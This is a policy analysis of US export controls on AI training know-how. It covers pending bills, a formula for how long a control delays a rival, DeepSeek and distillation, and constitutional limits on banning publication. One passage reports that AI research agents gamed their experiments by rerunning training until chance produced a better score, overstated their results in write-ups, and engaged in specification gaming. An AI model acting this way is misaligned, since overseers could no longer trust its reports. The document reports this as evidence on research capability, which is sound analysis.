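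Another of the bills, the US Senate's *ECRA Statute of Limitations Extension* (2026), would double the time limit for export cases from five years to ten. BIS would have ten years from the violation to begin a civil case by sending a formal charging letter, and prosecutors would have the same ten years to bring criminal charges. The sponsors argue that Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute. Leaks of know-how may take even longer, because some will come to light only when a former colleague changes jobs or a laboratory publishes its code.

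But the bill would still require exporters to keep records for only five years, so the access logs could be gone by the time an investigation began. The method would probably be common knowledge by then too, and a conviction could deter others but not undo the leak. Prosecutors did not need the extra time in Ding's case, since they brought charges less than two years after the first upload.

The ADVERSARIES Act would order BIS to review whether the American affiliates of blacklisted foreign companies can get controlled products that their parents cannot. The review is relevant to a Chinese laboratory that hires engineers through a company in California, though the bill requires only a review and recommendations. The China AI Power Report Act would require yearly assessments of China's AI capabilities for three years. The assessments would also cover attempts to acquire intellectual property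 illegally, which could give officials a better idea of how much know-how is leaking.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the time-limit bill as S. 5380, which went to the Senate Banking Committee on August 7. All four bills have companions in the House, but they will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year, starting in August 2026. Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* notes that everything except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure, so the public may not learn much about BIS's performance in the meantime.

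## How long a control would hold back a rival

Even if a control stops every rival laboratory from buying or licensing a withheld technique, or hiring people who know it, a rival can still make up for the missing technique with more chips or its own methods. A formula converts the technique's value into a delay, but it applies only while the rival has not rediscovered the technique.

### A formula for the lag

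Let g be the factor by which the technique would multiply the rival's effective compute, and let r be the factor by which that effective compute grows each year without the technique. After T years, the rival reaches the level that the technique would have given it today. That happens when r^T = g, so

T = ln(g) / ln(r)

| Value of the technique (g) | Rival's yearly growth (r) | Lag (T) |
|---|---|---|
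| 2 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 15 | 3.1 months |
| 10 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 15 | 10 months |

A rate of 3 fits a rival whose training compute stays the same while its methods improve about as fast as the 2024 estimate for pre-training. A rate of 15 fits a rival that also multiplies its training compute by five each year. A control on know-how therefore delays a rival longest when its chip supply is not growing, which is a reason to combine know-how controls with chip controls.

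A lag of several months can mean a small difference in quality. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. At that rate, a rival without a technique that doubles the efficiency of training would make only about 11 percent more errors than it would with the technique.

A rival can end the lag early by rediscovering the technique. If it takes six months to rediscover a technique worth a factor of 10, the control has delayed it by six months at most, even though the table gives 2.1 years.

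A leader that keeps inventing can keep a rival behind for longer than any one secret lasts. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year, that half of this progress (in logarithms) comes from secret techniques, and that each secret lasts a year. The rival always lacks the latest year's secrets, which improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.7. With r = 3, this puts it six months behind for as long as the pattern continues. If secrets last only six months, the lag falls to three months. How long secrets last therefore matters as much as how fast the leader discovers them.

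The formula treats g as fixed, but some techniques help more in larger runs. If g rises from 2 to 3 as the rival's runs grow, the lag at r = 3 rises from 7.6 months to a year. The formula also assumes that the rival's other research continues at the same speed. Without a technique that reduces the compute needed for every experiment, the rival would make fewer discoveries, which would lengthen the lag. However, a rival that smuggles or rents enough chips to double its training compute can make up for a factor of 2 immediately.

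### Rediscovering a technique by experiment

Rediscovery would take a long time if it needed computing power that the rival lacked. To estimate how much it needs, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, it uses the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

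Many of the experiments used very little compute by today's standards. Those in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 at full speed could perform in about 11 hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory needs across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

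Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The share was the same under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

The study probably underestimates how much compute rediscovery would take. It counts the experiments in the paper that introduced a technique but not the failed ones before it, and it often misses later work showing that the technique held up in large models. It also leaves out the know-how that closed laboratories have kept secret, which is what a control would cover. However, Barnett points out that researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

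The compute needed to develop innovations is also rising. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median such innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That hardware could do the work in 12 days at full speed, so a laboratory with tens of thousands of chips could still run many such projects. But Barnett measured only the compute behind a discovery, and the lag depends on how long a second team would take to repeat it.

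### What DeepSeek copied and what it invented

DeepSeek provides one of the few dated examples of a rival catching up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without revealing how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that R1 came out 130 days after the first proprietary model with an equal score.

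Those 130 days are an imperfect measure of how long OpenAI's secret lasted. OpenAI had the method before it released the model, so the secret was already older than the release. The release also showed everyone that reasoning models worked, which an export control on training methods would not have prevented. A method stays secret only until someone who rediscovers it is willing to publish, and DeepSeek published its own method along with the weights, so other laboratories no longer had to rediscover one themselves.

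Much of what DeepSeek used was already public. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five itself. Those five included a version of the mixture-of-experts design, which it had published in January 2024. Even that count may overstate DeepSeek's contribution, since developers tend to cite their own work. The other 12 came from elsewhere and were described in papers DeepSeek could read.

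DeepSeek also had to work around export controls on hardware. It trained on H800s, less capable chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* credits the company with getting more out of the connections between them. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told the publication that this engineering was impressive but that efficiency cannot replace raw compute at the frontier.

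Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, relied more clearly on published work. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the code for Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent had trained on H20s, chips that US rules then allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, a compact number format introduced by Google, and DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library that includes ZeRO. None of these was secret. The case shows how much a competent team could do without any unpublished American method. Gupta and colleagues also treat the model as evidence that chip controls are futile, which goes too far, since a model can be good for its date and still have needed more chips to be better.

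It is harder to say how much DeepSeek learned from the outputs of American models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After R1 came out, David Sacks, then at the White House, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. If that is right, DeepSeek built R1 partly by rediscovery and partly by copying, and would have needed more than 130 days on its own.

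### Distillation as a substitute for know-how

A distiller never sees the training recipe but can use the finished model to do some of the same work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to do this. The distiller can have the stronger model write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean a dataset, or grade the answers of the model being trained. For example, a laboratory without a good recipe for filtering data can have an American model grade a sample of its web pages.

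In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the stage of DeepSeek-R1's training that taught it to imitate good answers used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples.

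A third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as many as in R1's dataset. CNAS overstates the gap when it argues that even a third would be larger "by orders of magnitude". The companies also did not have equal shares. Just Security attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which leaves DeepSeek and Moonshot with about a fifth of the exchanges between them. However, these figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic caught, and a developer can gain a lot from a small number of well-chosen answers. DeepSeek, for example, used Claude mainly to grade answers.

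Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation from American models helped. A clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. In July 2026, after speculation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 using American companies' intellectual property, the US Treasury announced an investigation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*.

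The most useful estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind the United States, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. It compares following to drafting in a cycling race, where the rider behind uses less energy. Drafting includes not only distillation but also theft, buying the same training environments, copying efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and picking up ideas from blog posts and parties.

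All of that together would be worth about seven months. By the lag formula, seven months corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in effective compute if r is 3, and 4.9 if r is 15. An export control on know-how would block only part of what a rival learns from the leader, because it would not apply to blog posts or a model's answers and would not stop theft. If the estimate is roughly right, even a well-enforced control would add less than seven months to the present gap.

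Closing the distillation route takes other measures, such as checking who a model's customers are. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) doubts that technical defences alone would change developers' incentives to distil. Country-based rules also fall short, according to the Atlantic Council, partly because current export law allows US developers to serve Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as OpenAI and Google have reportedly done.

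### How far behind rivals are at the end of 2026

Recent estimates of the gap range from about two months to nine. Raschka counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model to reach a given score on a common index and the day an open-weight model with the same score had its weights made public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by this measure when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had not released a better model.

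The gap is wider on other tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, suggests the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American developers make distillation harder. These figures all exclude models that leading laboratories have built but not released, so the gap in know-how could be larger than the gap in products.

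The gap between American and Chinese models is surprisingly small given the difference in chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If chips were the only difference, a 16-fold shortage would mean a lag of about a year at r = 15 and two and a half years at r = 3. Drafting may explain why the actual gap is smaller, but it may also be because American companies divide their chips among several competing laboratories and a very large number of customers.

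Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can legally buy any chip and hire from any American laboratory, so its lag suggests that the leading companies already keep their methods from domestic rivals fairly well, though Amazon may also have put less effort into an open model. An export control lengthens a foreign rival's lag only if it blocks know-how that the rival would otherwise have obtained, and companies already have commercial reasons to withhold most of their know-how.

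### Whether AI systems can do the rediscovering

A secret would not last as long if a rival could use AI agents to find it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment close to that situation. Two models tried to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. SDPO teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI agent received 3,000 hours of chip time and another existing method to beat, but no internet access.

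GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, or 35 percent if one ignores how much its method slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from older methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. A rival that relied on such agents would need experts to check everything.

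Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best result by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. Their difficulty suggests that the experience needed to make an idea work can remain valuable after the idea is public, which supports the case for protecting know-how. But this was one method, and agents that fail at one discovery may succeed at others.

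AI agents have also failed at broader research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent.

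Agents are improving much faster at the routine parts of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 35 percent at launching them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the trend in public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

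How long a control would hold back a rival may depend on whether the know-how is a new idea or a well-chosen setting. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete in a contest to train a small language model efficiently, over about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching for optimisers, tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed fresh records set by people to keep improving. A rival's agents could therefore soon work out the best cut-off for a data filter, while a new kind of filter might stay secret for longer.

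In a similar experiment from July 2026, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models worked on a speed record for training an image classifier. Claude Fable 5 got the best result, but it also did the most specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose). The task was small and had a clear score, which makes it much easier than finding a better way to train a frontier model.

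Faster research would shorten the lag in months without necessarily narrowing the gap in ability. In the earlier example, the leader's secrets last a year and put its rival six months behind. If AI doubles the pace of discovery on both sides and halves how long secrets last, the lag falls to three months. But the field now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six, so the rival still lacks secrets worth a factor of 1.7. If only the leader has the best research agents, it will find new techniques faster than the rival can rediscover them, and the gap will grow.

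### RAND's model of how controls fail

The lag formula describes one rival, but a government may also worry about how many others will eventually obtain the same capability. Sytsma models this with actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As hardware and methods improve, the cost falls and more actors find the capability worth acquiring. More actors then want it than the government will tolerate, so the government has to monitor and restrain the rest.

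Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost falls threefold a year. After two years it costs about $11 million, and after four years about $1.2 million. A control that doubles the cost at every date delays each buyer by 7.6 months, the time it takes the cost to halve, but the number of buyers who can afford the capability still grows. A control can therefore weaken even if nobody repeals it, loosens it or finds a new way around it.

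In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. The outcome depends on whether the burden of enforcement eventually exceeds what the government can sustain. A government can delay that point by choosing enforcement methods whose burden rises slowly as the number of actors grows. The burden of enforcing controls on know-how rises quickly, because each new laboratory with something to hide adds staff, conversations and job moves to watch, and these take more effort to inspect than a few large data centres.

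Raising the cost also has the most effect on actors who were barely willing to pay. A small company might give up on a capability that became twice as expensive, but a leading Chinese laboratory with state support probably would not, so a control would delay such a rival rather than deter it. Because a control may not contain a rival permanently, Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences against the harms AI could cause. Some of those harms require other inputs, which may stay scarce and controllable after the models have spread.

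How long a control delays a rival depends partly on where the buyers it hinders turn instead. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users switch between channels that a government can monitor and channels it cannot when policy changes their relative costs, and examines when such a policy works, achieves little or makes proliferation worse. The model applies well to know-how. If BIS makes a licensed joint venture slow and expensive, a foreign laboratory may instead hire two of the American partner's engineers, and BIS will know less about what the laboratory has learned.

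## Published research: exemptions, constitutional limits and costs

Posting an unclassified efficiency technique on a public website takes it outside US export controls, no matter how valuable it is. A company that could not get a licence to sell the technique to a Chinese laboratory could still publish it, making it available to all of them for free. Congress or BIS could try to close this gap by banning publication, but a ban would face constitutional objections that a licence requirement for private sales mostly avoids, and would burden researchers far more.

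### The two exclusions and the policy behind them

The export regulations do not apply to published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This can be done through a website, a public library, a journal open to any subscriber or a conference open to the interested public. A manuscript sent to co-authors, reviewers or editors also counts, as long as the author intends it to become public if it is accepted.

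A second exclusion covers work done before publication. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Technology from such research is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion matters because most discussion of a new method takes place before a paper exists.

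The policy behind this exclusion dates from the Cold War, when the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for its armed forces. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that much technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. President Reagan therefore made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wants to keep federally funded research secret must classify it, and must consider doing so before it awards the grant. A September 27 statement held by the Reagan Library (1985) presents the policy as a response to widespread concern that efforts to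 stop technology leaks could restrain scientific exchange.

NSDD-189 offers little protection to an AI company. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, the source of most efficiency know-how. It also makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive revealed a loophole. Even so, the policy has lasted. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, reports that Under Secretary Carter told officials in a later Defense Department memo not to restrict fundamental research unless it was classified.

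### One optimiser in three places

Suppose BIS lists a family of optimisers and requires a licence to send them to China, but leaves both exclusions unchanged. A university and two companies then independently discover the same new optimiser, which halves the computation needed for training.

At the university, a professor and two doctoral students, one of them Chinese, plan to publish their research. They can discuss every detail of it without a licence, even if no journal accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. A research contract can remove that freedom. LBNL, a US national laboratory in Berkeley, warns that the exclusion does not cover projects whose sponsor must approve publication or that restrict the team by citizenship. BIS does let a sponsor check a draft for patentable inventions or for the sponsor's own confidential information. The exclusion covers only what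 the research produces, so if a company lends the professor its secret training code for the experiments, showing that code to the Chinese student may still require a licence.

One of the companies often publishes its research and expects to publish the optimiser. It can use the same exclusion, because BIS's definition does not depend on who employs the researchers. But its managers review every paper and sometimes hold one back because it would help competitors. While they can do that, the researchers are not free to publish, so the optimiser probably falls under the regulations until the managers approve its release. Until then, the company might need a licence to let its Chinese staff work on a technique it expects to publish.

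The other company decides at once to keep the optimiser secret. Under BIS's rule, results become subject to the regulations once a company decides to keep them proprietary, so the company needs a licence to sell the optimiser to a Chinese laboratory or explain it to the laboratory's engineers. If BIS refuses the licence, the company can change its mind and publish the optimiser, which ends the licence requirement.

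Few companies would publish the optimiser out of spite, because their competitors would get it too. But some owners of know-how lose little by publishing. A start-up may want attention more than secrecy, and a Chinese laboratory could fund the start-up's open research instead of buying its secrets. An employee could also post the method without permission. That might well be trade-secret theft, but the definition of "published" does not mention the owner's consent, and a licence requirement would do little good once the method was public.

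### What it would take to close the gap

BIS already limits the exemption for published material for two other kinds of item. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless it meets extra conditions. Certain files for making guns also stay under the regulations if someone posts them online in a form that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly. Nuclear and patent law offer stricter models for such limits.

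| Change to the law | Existing model | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep listed training code controlled after publication | Encryption software | A paper that explains the method in words and equations |
| Control only files that are ready to run | Files for making guns | Source code that needs adapting, as well as the paper |
| Require permission before anyone publishes a listed technique | Encryption rules of the 1990s | Techniques that officials have not heard of |
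| Make a whole class of research secret from the moment of discovery | Nuclear weapons data | The same discovery in another country |
| Order inventors to keep patent applications secret | Invention Secrecy Act | Anything that nobody tries to patent |

The rule on gun files is the easiest model to copy, since BIS would only have to add a paragraph about ready-to-run training programs. But copying it would also achieve the least, because a laboratory with good engineers can write its own optimiser from a clear description, while the owner of a 3D printer may need the exact file. A rule that made much difference would have to cover explanations as well as code, and explanations have the strongest protection under the US Constitution.

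None of the changes would stop a foreign developer from publishing. When DeepSeek published the method behind R1, laboratories everywhere could read it, and an American ban would only have stopped Americans from publishing similar work.

### The encryption cases

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government order or licensing scheme that stops speech before it happens. The closest cases for AI come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to publish encryption programs on the internet.

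Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper about it, its source code (fewer than four printed pages) and instructions in English. The State Department told him that all three needed a licence. It reversed its position on the paper only after Bernstein sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. By then the Commerce Department ran the licensing scheme, and officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court. The majority held that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it applied directly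 to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked a firm deadline and court review.

The government argued that source code was different from other writing because it could control a computer. The majority answered that cryptographers use code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code keeps its protection even when it has a useful function. It thought the English instructions had an even stronger claim to protection than the code. By that reasoning, a few pages of prose on how to filter web text would be better protected than the program that does the filtering.

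The majority also stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech or that every licensing scheme for encryption would fail, and it took no position on compiled object code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, which they compare to object code. They misread the ruling when they write that the Ninth Circuit had refused to protect object code. Their view of algorithms is better supported, because engineers write, read and argue about algorithms in a way that nobody does with billions of weights.

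Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that national security can outweigh that protection, and that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest. They sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

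### How the encryption controls ended

Neither case produced a final answer from an appeals court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case and withdrew its opinion in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it. Before the rehearing, the government loosened the rules on open-source encryption software. Bernstein argued the new rules were still too strict, but he lost in 2003 because the judge found he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

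This leaves AI companies with less protection than the story of the "crypto wars" suggests. The *Junger* ruling binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, where judges may follow the well-reasoned *Bernstein* appeal ruling but are no longer bound by it.

Litigation may also be too slow to help a company that wants to publish. Almost five years passed between Bernstein's first complaint and the looser rules. A trial judge ordered the government to stop enforcing the old rules in 1997, but suspended that order during the appeal. If an efficiency secret lasts a year, an unconstitutional ban on publishing it could remain in force for several years after the information is no longer secret. A company could ask a court for faster relief, but Bernstein's case suggests that such an order might also be suspended.

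The government's retreat on encryption controls is weak evidence that a control on AI know-how would collapse too. The encryption controls inconvenienced a growing number of people because, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out, ordinary people needed encryption to send private messages and credit card numbers. By contrast, hardly anyone needs an unpublished optimiser. Encryption software also ran on a home computer, while an efficiency technique is most valuable to someone with thousands of AI chips. And Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code, whereas most owners of efficiency know-how want to keep it secret. The episode is therefore a good guide to what would happen if the government tried to license AI papers, but not to whether it could license sales of know-how.

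### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

The government did once persuade a court to stop a magazine article, in March 1979, when *The Progressive* was about to print Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" whoever produces it. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information, only that it fit the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the law required.

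In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a federal judge in the Western District of Wisconsin first issued a temporary order and then, on March 28, blocked the article. He found that publication threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the United States, a test based on the Supreme Court's 1971 decision that let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers. No higher court reviewed the ruling on its merits. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, others soon published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November, after a delay of about eight months.

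Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, but they also think the same test would apply and would be very hard to meet. The danger of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, whereas they find no clear precedent for blocking publication because of a speculative danger, even one to human survival. Blocking publication of an optimiser would be harder still to justify, because a rival that reads about it must still spend months training a model, and any harm depends on what the rival then does with that model. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that nobody can take back a published technique, so waiting for proof means waiting too long. That argument meets the "irreparable" part of the test, but not the "direct" or "immediate" parts.

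The government would also need a new law to classify private AI research. Mark and Scher find no existing power to do so, and expect courts to demand clear authority from Congress for such an important step. Prosecuting leaks in a public trial could also reveal more of the secret, which is one reason prosecutors seldom bring cases over leaked nuclear data. In a trial over an AI technique, they might have to explain in open court why it was worth hiding.

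The government silences private inventors more routinely through patent law. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it impose a secrecy order on a patent application if disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), the inventor gets no patent and may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order, and most orders concern inventions developed with government involvement. The government renews most orders year after year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

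Secrecy orders have become more common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020, and 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Some, called "John Doe" orders, apply to people with no government connection, and there were 39 of these in 2017. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) called them a constitutional anomaly but noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court.

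The lack of successful challenges does not mean that a court has ruled orders on patent applications lawful. The orders would also be of little use against leaks of secret know-how, which its owners have no reason to patent. They might catch only inventors who planned to disclose a technique in return for a patent, and those inventors could avoid an order by publishing a paper instead of applying.

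### Licensing a sale instead of a publication

Most of the reasoning in *Bernstein* fits badly when a company sells an optimiser to one buyer under a confidentiality agreement, because the company is not trying to tell the public anything. The dissenting judge thought that most people who received encryption code wanted it for what it did, not for the ideas in it, and that argument fits the sale rather well. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research, but think they may give commercial research less protection. They cite a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and the judge let the charge stand.

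In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on Americans training designated foreign terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, reasoning that any support could free resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. By analogy, a ban on selling know-how to a Chinese military laboratory looks fairly safe from constitutional challenge. The analogy is weaker for a ban on selling to a Chinese company that makes shopping assistants, and weaker still for a ban that covers every Chinese company.

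A licensing rule would still affect some speech. The Ninth Circuit found that export rules can raise a First Amendment problem even when the listeners are foreign, because the right belongs to the speaker. An engineer who needs a licence to discuss a listed optimiser with a colleague from Shanghai has a stronger complaint than a company that needs one to sell a file. BIS could reduce the constitutional risk by defining the technique clearly, setting a firm deadline for licensing decisions and allowing appeals to a court.

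BIS would also need evidence. The Sixth Circuit noted that a government defending limits on speech must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will materially reduce them. This standard is easier to meet than the one for stopping a publication, but it is still significant. A company's lawyers could point out that estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary widely, and that even a well-enforced control might add only a few months to China's lag.

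### What open research could lose

The encryption rules show what happens to researchers when publishing requires permission. In Bernstein's case, one witness reported that officials had found him in violation for posting a program online. Another, Junger, said he had censored his own work. A third, Philip Zimmermann, had been criminally investigated for publishing encryption software. The Ninth Circuit also quoted a 1996 report in which companies admitted they had good reason not to criticise the officials who decided on their licences. The witnesses supported Bernstein, so their statements prove that the harm was real but not how common it was.

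The United States considered controls on AI itself in November 2018, when the Commerce Department published a notice, "Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies", asking for public comment. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Flynn (2020) argued against new controls on general-purpose AI software and untrained algorithms. He thought they would damage American research and would not stop the software from spreading. He favoured controls on chipmaking equipment instead, along with narrow ones on military data and software for particular uses.

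Much of Flynn's argument concerns open-source tools. Companies were giving away their software libraries because outsiders improved them for free and new employees arrived already knowing how to use them. American researchers developed and shared these tools online, so a control would have cut them off from one another as well as from foreigners. Flynn compared the result to a world in which everyone else has Wikipedia and Americans have to mail each other encyclopedias. Open tools also help Chinese companies train large models, as Tencent's use of Microsoft's free DeepSpeed library shows. A publication rule can't keep these tools from Chinese companies without also keeping them from American students.

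A control on publication can't separate allies from rivals either. BIS can require a licence for a sale to China and none for a sale to Britain, but a paper published in one country can be read in both. A researcher at a British university would lose access to a listed American technique just as a Chinese researcher would, unless the American author shared it privately.

Flynn also expected a loss of talent, because many of the best AI researchers in the United States are immigrants and many American-born ones want to work with them. Controls that restricted who could join a project, or what colleagues could tell each other, would make American laboratories less attractive. This is a forecast, but the optimiser example illustrates how it could happen. If publishing the optimiser no longer exempted it from the controls, the professor would need a licence to teach it to the Chinese student,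 and might find it simpler to choose a different student.

The rules would burden small companies more than large ones, as Flynn also argued. If checking techniques against the list took two full-time lawyers, they would make up a tenth of the staff at a company of 20 people and a thousandth at a company of 2,000. The small company might avoid publishing anything close to a listed technique.

Safety researchers would lose too, because they use the same methods as everyone else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more useful and also gave researchers a way to train them to refuse harmful requests. Mark and Scher describe a 2025 experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it more malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Other researchers can repeat and extend such work only if they know how to train models, and a university can afford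 more of it if the methods are cheap. Most of these experiments work well enough with ordinary public techniques, so the loss would come later, as those techniques fell behind.

A ban on publication would also concentrate knowledge. A leading AI company could keep using its own discoveries, and its staff would learn about them at work. Academics and small companies learn mostly from papers, so they would fall further behind. If Barnett is right that many innovations take only a few chips to develop, these groups are a significant source of progress. The government would also have fewer independent experts to consult about what the leading companies were doing, and it would need some of those experts to write the control list.

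Parts of Flynn's paper are out of date. Flynn assumed that AI software could do only narrow tasks once trained, and that companies wanted their general-purpose software to spread as widely as possible. Today's most valuable models are general-purpose, and their developers closely guard the training methods. Flynn's evidence is strong against controlling published tools but much weaker against controlling secret methods.

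### Whether a control on sales would spare research

Supporters of a narrow control can therefore reply that it would remove almost nothing from the public record, because leading laboratories already withhold their best methods. A rule that only required a licence to sell those methods to China would leave everyone as free to publish as before.

This would be easier to test with good statistics on what share of their methods the laboratories published in 2025 and 2026, but most of the evidence is indirect. For example, OpenAI did not disclose the training method of its first reasoning model, and Barnett's catalogue of innovations could not include closed laboratories' secrets.

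Researchers still publish plenty of useful work, including DeepSeek's method for R1 and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. These examples suggest that much of the recent public research comes from people whom a control on the leading American companies' secrets would not directly affect. They do not show how often those companies also publish important work.

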